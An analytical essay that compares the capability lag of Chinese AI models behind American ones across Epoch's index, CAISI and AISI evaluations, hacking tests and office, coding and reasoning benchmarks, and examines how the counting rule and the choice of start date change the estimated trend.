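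The Bayesian calculation produces many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the data. A model's published score is the average over those sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The calculation does not use release dates, countries or computing budgets, so it does not assume that newer or American models are better.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, received funding from Google DeepMind, and researchers from the company's safety team worked on it with Epoch. Epoch says it has full rights over the index and runs it independently. Google also seems unlikely to benefit from the US-China result, since most of the American models that set the dates come from OpenAI.

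Points on the scale have no meaning by themselves, but when Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. If that still holds, the gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 implies that Kimi K3 can handle tasks about half as long. A gain of 14 points a year would imply a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the four months that others have measured directly.

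### Epoch's seven months

To compare the US and China, Epoch AI lists the models that had the highest score in their country when they came out. It drops the first one on each side, Meta's LLaMA-65B and the Chinese Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely to be at the true frontier. It then calculates the lag for each day using the rule described earlier, counting back to when American models moved more than a point above the best Chinese score.

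The average lag since 2023 is seven months, ranging from four to 14, and every model at the overall frontier was American. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The published scores behind the average end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3 from that April. The seven-month figure is an average over about two and a half years in which the lag varied a lot, although people quote it as current.

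Applying the same rule to the later scores that Epoch AI published with its study of open-weight models puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind at its release on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 points, and the first American model to score more than a point higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. The lag grows between releases, so this is consistent with a daily average nearer seven months.

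CAISI and Epoch mostly agree about how capable DeepSeek V4 Pro is, but they measure its lag from different dates. Epoch's scores put it at about 150, which is GPT-5's score by definition. CAISI counts from GPT-5's release and gets a lag of eight and a half months. Epoch's rule counts from November, when Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 and its near-equals, so V4 Pro was only a little over five months behind. Three months of the difference between the headline figures can therefore come from whether the lag is counted from when American models reached a level or from when they surpassed it. Neither choice is wrong, but the date they reached it is the one that matters for judging how much warning the American frontier gives of a new capability.

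### The margin of error in months

Epoch publishes an interval for each model but none for the average lag. The table converts the intervals for several models into months by dividing their widths by 14 points a year. It uses three editions of the index, the last of which is the September 2026 data behind Epoch AI's estimate of the American trend.

| Model | Edition | Score | 90% interval | Width in months |
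| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | December 2025 | 146.8 | 144.5 to 148.8 | 3.7 |
| o3 | May 2026 | 147.3 | 144.2 to 154.3 | 8.6 |
| o3 | September 2026 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 145.1 | 142.8 to 147.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | December 2025 | 145.3 | 139.8 to 153.2 | 11.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | May 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | September 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 | 4.3 |

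Some of these intervals are wider than the lag itself, but the May intervals overstate the uncertainty about the lag. In that edition even GPT-5 had an interval, from 146.4 to 157.6, although Epoch fixes its score at 150. The intervals of other models were stretched upwards by a similar amount, so most of the stretch was probably uncertainty about the scale as a whole, which shifts American and Chinese scores together and doesn't change the gap between them. Epoch's current method gives no interval to GPT-5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other fixed model, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two.

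The September interval for Kimi K3 is a better guide. With Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, the gap is between 2.8 and 7.8 points, or 2.4 to 6.7 months, with a central estimate of 4.4. The true range is somewhat wider because this leaves out the uncertainty in Fable's score. An average over many models and several years should be steadier, but the improvement is limited because all the estimates share the same benchmarks and anchors.

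### One number for many skills

Both versions of IRT assume that a single ability explains a model's results on every test, so a more able model would be expected to do better on all of them. CAISI rates Opus 4.6 as 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means it has about three times the odds of solving any given task. Yet DeepSeek narrowly beat Opus on four of the nine tests and scored 14 to 17 points lower on three others, which does not look like random variation around a single ability.

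*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, rebuilds Epoch's model to allow for several abilities and identifies four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. The richer model is less stable. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution that placed the human reference groups differently and moved some forecast dates by months or years.

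Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model that scores 160 overall, but worse on other tests. These indices can show that a Chinese model is weaker in one field than its overall score suggests. But Epoch rescales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show that one field is advancing faster than the others.

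### Thin data

A model needs only four benchmark scores to enter the index, and two models may not be scored on the same four. Estimates based on so little data can be very uncertain, as with Qwen3-Max. It had the highest Chinese score in the December 2025 edition, at 145.28, just ahead of another Alibaba model at 145.26, but the interval around its score was nearly a year wide. In the May edition the interval had grown to 19.6 points, or almost 17 months.

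Epoch takes some scores from developers' reports, and it admits that developers may pick their best ones. To reduce this bias, it also runs its own tests and collects independent rankings. In a passage added to its documentation, Epoch says there is some evidence that open-weight models are tuned to benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones. If so, the index understates the gap between them. IRT does not correct for this tuning. When a model has been trained on a test's questions, its inflated score raises its estimated ability, which in turn raises its predicted scores on tests it hasn't taken.

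When it published the method, Epoch AI called it "just an early attempt" and listed infrastructure for like-for-like scores among the work still to do.

### Which American models were tested

A backward-looking lag starts on the date when an American model first reached a given level, so leaving out an American model can make the estimate too short. CAISI's July report describes how it ran models from OpenAI and Anthropic and mentions no other American developer. Gemini 3 Pro came out three weeks before GPT-5.2, and the two are 0.3 points apart in Epoch's May scores. If CAISI's 35 models include none from Google, Gemini 3 Pro may have been the first American model at GLM-5.2's level, and the lag would be 6.9 months instead of 6.1.

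Epoch's general index is also missing a score near the top of its scale, for Claude Mythos Preview, which has a score on the cybersecurity index. This doesn't affect the lag estimate for Kimi K3, because American models had passed its level before Mythos Preview existed. It will affect the estimate for the first Chinese model to reach about 161. Epoch's rule would count Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, as the first American model at that level. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview two months earlier, so the estimated lag would be two months too short.

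### Scores that change afterwards

Epoch estimates all its models' scores together, so a new benchmark result for one model can change the scores of others. Between the December and May editions, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.60 to 146.46, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 152.87 to 150.94. Each change equals about a month and a half of American progress.

Under the one-point rule, a change of this size can move a lag by several months. In the December edition, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points below o3, so its lag was measured from o3's release in April 2025 and came to 7.5 months. In the May edition, the same model was 0.8 points below o3, which counts as a tie. Its lag is then measured from the release of a stronger American model, which came no later than GPT-5 in August, so the lag could be as short as 3.8 months.

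## How the gap differs from task to task

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was 4.4 months behind the American frontier on Epoch's general index. On Artificial Analysis's private test of office work, only one model, released five weeks earlier, beat it. On Epoch's test of spotting mistakes in half-built furniture, Kimi K3 was about seven months behind. In a joint British and American hacking test, it never took full control of the target program in 41 tries, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

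A model that trails on average can still lead on some tasks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, but trailed it on both general indexes. A first place in one ranking therefore doesn't show that China has caught up. Likewise, a security official can't infer from a general lag of four months how soon a Chinese model will have a particular skill. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI warns readers not to extend its hacking results to other abilities.

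The best Chinese model also depends on the task. Kimi K3 is strong at office work and can read images, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best Chinese model at hacking but can't read images. The top American model varies too. GPT-6 Astra scores highest on the furniture test, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest on a test of drawing floor plans. Results from different domains shouldn't be combined as if they came from one Chinese model.

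### Office work, web pages and code

Kimi K3's best result on a private benchmark came on AA-Briefcase, the office-work test. Artificial Analysis bases the overall rating on marking checklists, quality of analysis and presentation. Kimi K3 met 51% of the checklist items, compared with 56% for Claude Fable 5 and 42% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. It was about level with Fable 5 on quality of analysis, at 1754 to 1744. It was weaker on presentation, scoring 1471 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 1660, so judges should prefer Sol's documents about three times in four.

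Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, so the lag on this test was 1.2 months. Artificial Analysis has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, a similarly capable model from April. If Mythos Preview could have matched Fable 5's score, the lag was 3.3 months. Moonshot could not have trained on the questions, and the tasks are long.

Chinese models have also led or nearly led in Arena's votes on web-page design. GLM-5.2 was second on the web-development ranking after its release in June, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Kimi K3 was first in July. These votes are better evidence than votes on long proofs, because a voter can see whether a page looks good. They are still weak evidence of the quality of the code behind the page. The Chinese lead had ended by mid-October.

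Z.ai's GLM models rank at or near the top of some agentic coding tests. GLM-5.2 came first among all models on PostTrainBench, a test of long-running coding work, and GLM-5.3 came second on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports an average rank of 4.50 for GLM-5.3 and 2.88 for Fable 5, the leader. The testers ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, so the result doesn't depend on Z.ai's tools. Fable 5 was about two months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. KrASIA adds that the result doesn't make GLM-5.3 the stronger model overall.

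The gap is different on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. The table compares CAISI's July scores on PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of bug-fixing tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
| PortBench (private) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |

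GLM-5.2 trails the best American model by 14 points on the public test and by 38 on the private one, PortBench. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, also beat GLM-5.2 on PortBench, so the lag there is more than four months. CAISI stresses that PortBench is free of contamination, which may explain part of the difference between the two gaps. PortBench tasks may also be harder for GLM-5.2, since Chinese models can do well on private tests, as Kimi K3 did on AA-Briefcase.

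The American models also differ from each other. On PortBench, Opus 4.8 is 17 points behind GPT-5.5, almost as far as GLM-5.2 is behind Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4.8 is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5. A weak score from one Chinese model on one coding test could reflect what its developer concentrated on, and several Chinese models would need to share the weakness to suggest a national pattern. There is some evidence of a shared weakness on PortBench, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%.

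### Mathematics and science

Chinese models are level with American ones on competition mathematics. Across CAISI's three high-school tests, GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3%, Mythos Preview 97.4% and GPT-5.5 98.4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 96.4%, within a point of Claude Opus 4.8. These tests are saturated, so the scores don't give a useful estimate of the lag.

As of summer 2026, Chinese models match US models on easier mathematics problems but lag on harder ones. Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, which implies a lag of at least seven months.

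The science tests show a milder version of the same pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, about the same as Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. On the olympiad problems in FrontierScience, which require working out a short answer, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%. That 8.5-point difference is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be much smaller.

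### Puzzles and pictures

ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles whose rules a model has to work out from a few examples. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out about five months after American models first reached its ARC-AGI-2 score. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Chinese model, was at least six months behind. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* notes that it came out in January 2026 and scored below xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025.

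Epoch's furniture test measures whether a model can connect a photograph with written and drawn instructions. Epoch's staff assembled three pieces of IKEA furniture with deliberate mistakes and took 60 photographs at different stages. According to IT之家, the model gets a photograph, the official manual, a tool for enlarging images and a Python interpreter. The model has to decide whether there is a mistake, name the step where it happened and say roughly what went wrong.

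GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.1 70% and Claude Opus 5 61%. Claude Opus 4.5, the leader in November 2025, had scored 28%. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, was about seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the same gap for open-weight models as a group.

If Kimi K3 scored around 35% on only 60 photographs, its standard error would be about 6 points. The best score rose by about 5 points a month over those ten months, so chance alone could move the lag by about two months in either direction. Photographs of the same piece of furniture are also not fully independent, which widens the range a little more. Some of the scores also depend on a model's habits. Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen models nearly always assumed there was a mistake, while earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic often failed to find any.

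Two of the leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, couldn't be tested because they don't accept images, so their gap in visual reasoning can't be expressed as a lag in months.

Kimi K3 did better on a second test of spatial reasoning, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which each model draws floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each. Kimi K3 ranks 20th, but most of the 19 American models above it came out later. The oldest of the 19 is GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, so the lag is 2.8 months. Kimi K3 also beat several American models from the spring, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. The lag is seven months on furniture but under three on floor plans, so "visual reasoning" is too broad a category for a single estimate.

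### Long tasks and factual reliability

METR's time horizon would be the natural measure for long agentic tasks, but it covers few Chinese models. The most recent result, given in a comment on *How far behind are open models?*, is for a Kimi K2 model in November 2025. Its time horizon was 58 minutes at the usual 50% success rate, or 15 minutes at 80%. That was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so the lag was around nine months.

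That result is more than a year old, and METR has since changed its method. Moonshot alone has released four stronger models, K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro. Newer results on long tasks are mixed. GLM-5.2 led PostTrainBench and Kimi K3 nearly led AA-Briefcase, but both fell well short of the American models in a long simulated attack on a computer network. A new METR measurement of a Chinese model would be the most useful addition to this evidence.

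There is less evidence on factual reliability, or how often a model states something false instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Chinese models had fallen slightly further behind on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual reliability, but it gave no scores, so the size of the lag is unknown. The test is also described in the article as a recent addition, although Artificial Analysis has included a factual-recall test in its index since January.

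### Hacking

Governments have tested hacking more thoroughly than any other domain. AISI's study, published in July, used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI sorted them into four levels, from those for a technically minded beginner to those for someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

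At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack step by step. In the range called "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a company's network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was new.

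AISI's headline finding is that the two Chinese models trail by four to seven months. That is a fair summary for GLM-5.2 but understates DeepSeek's lag, which must be more than seven months on the range.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, but the results don't show whether it lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI adds that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

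CAISI's separate estimate agrees with AISI's short tasks, placing GLM-5.2's hacking level with that of Opus 4.6. The gap in scores was still large:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| ExploitBench | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |

The lag can be short even though the gap in scores is large, because the American frontier jumped in April. AISI describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest advances in hacking ability it has seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier from just before that jump. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

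#### Kimi K3

The joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, published on 23 July, shows how far Kimi K3 was behind the models that had made that jump. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from running the faulty code to making V8 execute commands of the attacker's choice.

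The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 earned its points on the earlier milestones and never reached the last one, which the American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The gap in finished attacks is therefore wider than the overall scores suggest.

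On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished in six and seven of theirs. The network has no defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so the test measures the ability to attack weakly protected systems.

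The institutes did not convert these results into months, but CAISI's July table suggests a gap of at least 2.8 months on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 came out 2.8 months before Kimi K3 and scored 41% in that table, higher than Kimi K3 scored in the joint report. The comparison is rough because the two reports ran the test differently. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint one, a difference larger than the margin of error. Since GLM-5.2 did better on the joint test, the change in method probably doesn't explain why Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.5.

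#### GLM-5.3

Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) agreed that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself.

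Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference well within chance. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview in April, so GLM-5.3's lag on this measure was a little over four months. The article also reports that on an internal Anthropic test of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded fully on 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

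Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to draw attention to the risks of open-weight models, so it would help if an outside group repeated the comparison. Even if GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, that would not put it at the frontier. Both models completed an attack in 12% to 14% of attempts, while the leading American models in the July test did so for about half of the flaws, although the two tests may not count attempts in the same way.

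Epoch estimates a longer gap for the same model. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) finds that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. That gap is also longer than the four months that *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates for general ability earlier in the year.

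The date Epoch counted back from could explain much of its disagreement with Anthropic. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement in August is January or February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Six to seven months before 16 October, when Epoch published the finding, is mid-March to mid-April, and Mythos Preview launched on 7 April. If Epoch counted from October, the two would roughly agree about GLM-5.3's ability.

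This finding is almost certainly the source of a November claim in Tom's Hardware that an Epoch report had found a six-to-seven-month "gap in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The model and the number of months match Epoch's cyber finding, and the sentence before the claim is about cybersecurity. Epoch's summary compares GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier in hacking, not in general intelligence, so the figure can't be used to place GLM-5.3 on Epoch's general index.

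### The results side by side

Where the testers published no lag, the lag in the table is the time between the release of the earliest American model known to have scored higher and that of the Chinese model. A lag marked "at least" could be longer, because an older American model may also have scored higher.

| Domain and test | Chinese model | Best American result in the comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
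| Web-page design, Arena, July 2026 | Kimi K3, first | Below Kimi K3 | None |
| Long coding work, PostTrainBench, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, first | Below GLM-5.2 | None |
| Competition mathematics, CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, 97% | GPT-5.5, 98% | Too close to the maximum to measure |
| Office work, AA-Briefcase, July 2026 | Kimi K3, 1543 | Claude Fable 5, 1574 | 1.2 months |
| Software projects, FrontierSWE, August 2026 | GLM-5.3, second | Claude Fable 5, first | About 2 months |
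| Floor plans, Blueprint-Bench 2, autumn 2026 | Kimi K3, 20th | Gemini 4 Carbon, first | 2.8 months |
| Rewriting programs, PortBench, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, 42% | Claude Mythos Preview, 80% | At least 4 months |
| Abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 46% | GPT-5.5, 79% | About 5 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI, September 2026 | Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Astra, 80% | About 7 months |
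| Hard mathematics, FrontierMath, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.2 Pro, ahead of Kimi K3 | At least 7 months |
| Long tasks, METR, November 2025 | Kimi K2, 58 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about level | About 9 months |
| Hacking, short tasks, AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, about level | 4 months |
| Hacking, network attack, AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, about level | Nearly 7 months |
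| Hacking, ExploitBench, July 2026 | Kimi K3, 32% | Leading models, 76% | At least 2.8 months |
| Hacking, Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the gap is uneven

One explanation is that developers can train most easily for tasks that a program can check. A computer can mark a competition answer or run a piece of code thousands of times a day, and Chinese companies can buy such practice tasks cheaply on the market that Lambert describes. This fits the results on competition mathematics and coding but fits some others badly. Kimi K3 did poorly on ExploitBench, where a program can check every milestone, and nearly won on AA-Briefcase, which relies on AI judges to assess analysis and presentation.

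Automatic checking probably makes it possible to train a skill, but doesn't determine which skills a company trains. Z.ai's launch post, quoted by KrASIA, describes GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities". If that is accurate, much of its improvement in hacking came from practice at writing software. Strong coding results don't guarantee hacking skill, though, as Kimi K3 had shown a few weeks earlier.

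The Decoder proposes another explanation. Kimi K3 may have learned mostly through distillation from Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agentic work. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training data would contain few answers to them, which would leave Kimi K3 good at programming but poor at hacking. According to The Decoder, the joint test supports this because the American models showed their full hacking ability only with the filters off.

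That test is weak support for the theory, since Kimi K3 would have scored just as badly if Moonshot had not worked on hacking. Z.ai's models also fit the theory poorly. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, the opposite of what the theory predicts. GLM-5.3 then matched Mythos Preview on complete attacks, even though Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. The theory may still be right about Kimi K3, and about coding in general, where American models' answers are plentiful and easy to check.

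Another possibility is that a model must be larger to be good at many things at once. Developers with less computing power would then do best to concentrate on a few skills, as Z.ai seems to have done by building GLM-5.3 without image input. *GLM-5.3* (2026), in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says the simplest explanation for how such a small model can match the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its work.

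Size alone doesn't explain these differences, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the broader of the two models, but it was still seven months behind on furniture, and GLM-5.3 overtook it at hacking within weeks. A size effect should be easiest to see in factual recall, because a model without a search tool has to store its facts in its parameters. Comparing AA-Omniscience scores for Chinese and American models of similar size would test the effect of size better than any result in the table.

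## How to tell whether the gap is narrowing

On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on Epoch's general index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and American models had reached its score 7.1 months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. By 1 September it had grown to 5.9 months, although Kimi K3 had not changed. A newspaper can report that China is catching up or falling behind, depending on which two of those dates it compares.

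A sound test for a trend has five steps:

1. Choose one measure of capability.
2. Use a single edition of it for every date.
3. Cover the whole period, including the parts that don't fit the story.
4. List every model that set a record for its country.
5. Work out the lag for every day, including the days between releases.

The second step matters because Epoch revises its old scores when it adds new data, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The Artificial Analysis index fails this step for most of 2026 because its tests kept changing.

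### The record since GPT-4

Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 include scores for American and Chinese models on one scale, going back to early 2023. The table lists the models that have set a new Chinese record since late 2023, with their Epoch scores. The lag is the time since an American model first scored at least as high. "Lag before" is the previous Chinese record-holder's lag on the same day, and the last column is the score gap to the best American model at the time.

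| Chinese model and release date | Score | First American model at that level | Lag before (months) | Lag after (months) | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-34B, 2 Nov 2023 | 117.0 | GPT-4 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2, 7 May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-72B, 7 June 2024 | 125.3 | GPT-4 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 19 Sept 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.2 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
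| DeepSeek-V3, 26 Dec 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview | 6.2 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update), 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | o1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 29 Sept 2025 | 145.0 | o3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 Nov 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 Dec 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
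| Kimi K2.5, 27 Jan 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, 31 Mar 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.1, 7 Apr 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 8.0 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.6, 20 Apr 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.0 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 7.1 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The lag for Yi-34B is a minimum, because Epoch's data include almost no American models from before GPT-4. The list also stops in August 2026, so it leaves out GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

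Nine of the 17 releases did not shorten the lag, because they beat the previous Chinese model but did not match a further American model. It is fairer to compare the lag at similar points in the cycle. Its low points between September 2024 and July 2025 were 3.0, 3.4, 1.1 and 3.3 months. In 2026 they were 5.7, 4.6, 5.2 and 4.4 months. At these low points, China was therefore further behind in 2026 than a year or so earlier, although the lag has edged down since January 2026.

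The counting rule can matter a great deal when American progress is slow. On 18 September 2024, the rule in the table gives a lag of 18.2 months, while Epoch's rule, which treats scores within one point as equal, gives 6.7 months on the same scores. Only Epoch's rule counts Qwen2-72B, which scored 0.9 points below GPT-4, as level with it. This makes a large difference to the lag because American developers took almost a year to improve on GPT-4.

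The measured gap also depends on which edition of the scores is used. Epoch AI published a minimum lag of four months, but the September scores put DeepSeek-R1 only 1.1 months behind. Four months is roughly the time between the releases of OpenAI's o1-preview and R1, so the two models probably scored about the same in the older edition. In the September edition, R1 is four points ahead of o1-preview and three behind the full o1.

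### Reading the lag on the wrong day

The lag grows by one day every day between Chinese releases. Kimi K3 had the highest score of any Chinese model on Epoch's index from July until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in early November, unless GLM-5.3 outscored it in between. If GLM-5.3 did not, the lag grew from 4.4 months at Kimi K3's release to eight months by early November.

Release delays have the same effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has pushed back its release calendar. If a stronger model comes out a month late, the peak lag is a month longer, even if the model is just as good.

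An American release, by contrast, doesn't change the backward-looking lag. If a Chinese model matches an American model from March, that is still true after Anthropic launches a better one in November. The new model widens the gap in points and lengthens the forward-looking lag. Tom's Hardware argues that Claude Fable 5.2 has probably widened the six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. That is right for the gap in points, but a backward-looking lag would have grown only because time had passed.

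Averaging the lag over every day solves most of this problem. If only release-day figures are available, they should be compared with other release-day figures.

### One strong model, and where the line starts

Fitting a line through each country's records smooths out the cycle and shows whether the countries are converging. In July 2026, scaling01 did this on two indexes and got opposite answers.

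The author fitted S-shaped curves to scores on the Artificial Analysis index because the scores can't go above 100. The Chinese curve overtakes the American one in late 2027, although an endnote to the essay gives early 2027. Moonshot alone would pass Anthropic in February 2027. Chinese companies had been improving faster than American ones on this index since sometime between August and October 2025.

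When the trends on Epoch's index are drawn as straight lines, the Chinese line never catches up with the US line. Anthropic was gaining fastest of any company, at 25 points a year, or 18.1 without an estimated score for Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8.

Epoch's later scores also show the gap widening for the countries as a whole. A line through the twelve Chinese records from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3 rises by 10.7 points a year, while Epoch's American line rises by 14.2. The distance between the lines grows from 4 points in January 2025 to 9 in July 2026.

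But the result depends on where the Chinese line starts. The six Chinese records of 2026 rise by 20.5 points a year. If that pace continued and American models followed Epoch's line, China would take the lead in August 2027. Without Kimi K3, the pace falls to 16.4 points a year, so most of China's apparent advantage in pace comes from one model.

That comparison is also unfair because it sets a few fast months in China against almost two years in the United States. American records rose at a rate of 18.6 points a year in 2026, and using 2026 records for both countries moves the crossover to early 2031. The same table can therefore produce a crossover in 2027, in 2031 or never, depending on which starting date the analyst chooses.

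The longer fit deserves the most weight because it uses the most models and roughly matches the period of Epoch's American line. But it is based on twelve data points, each with an error of two or three points. None of these dates is a good basis for policy. Artificial Analysis has also replaced the version of the index behind its crossover, so nobody can check whether those trends continued.

### When the frontier speeds up

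A steady lag in months becomes a wider gap in points if American models start to improve faster. Epoch AI has estimated that the best score on its index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It also cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. A seven-month lag is a gap of 4.7 points if the best score grows 8 points a year, and 8.8 points if it grows 15 points a year.

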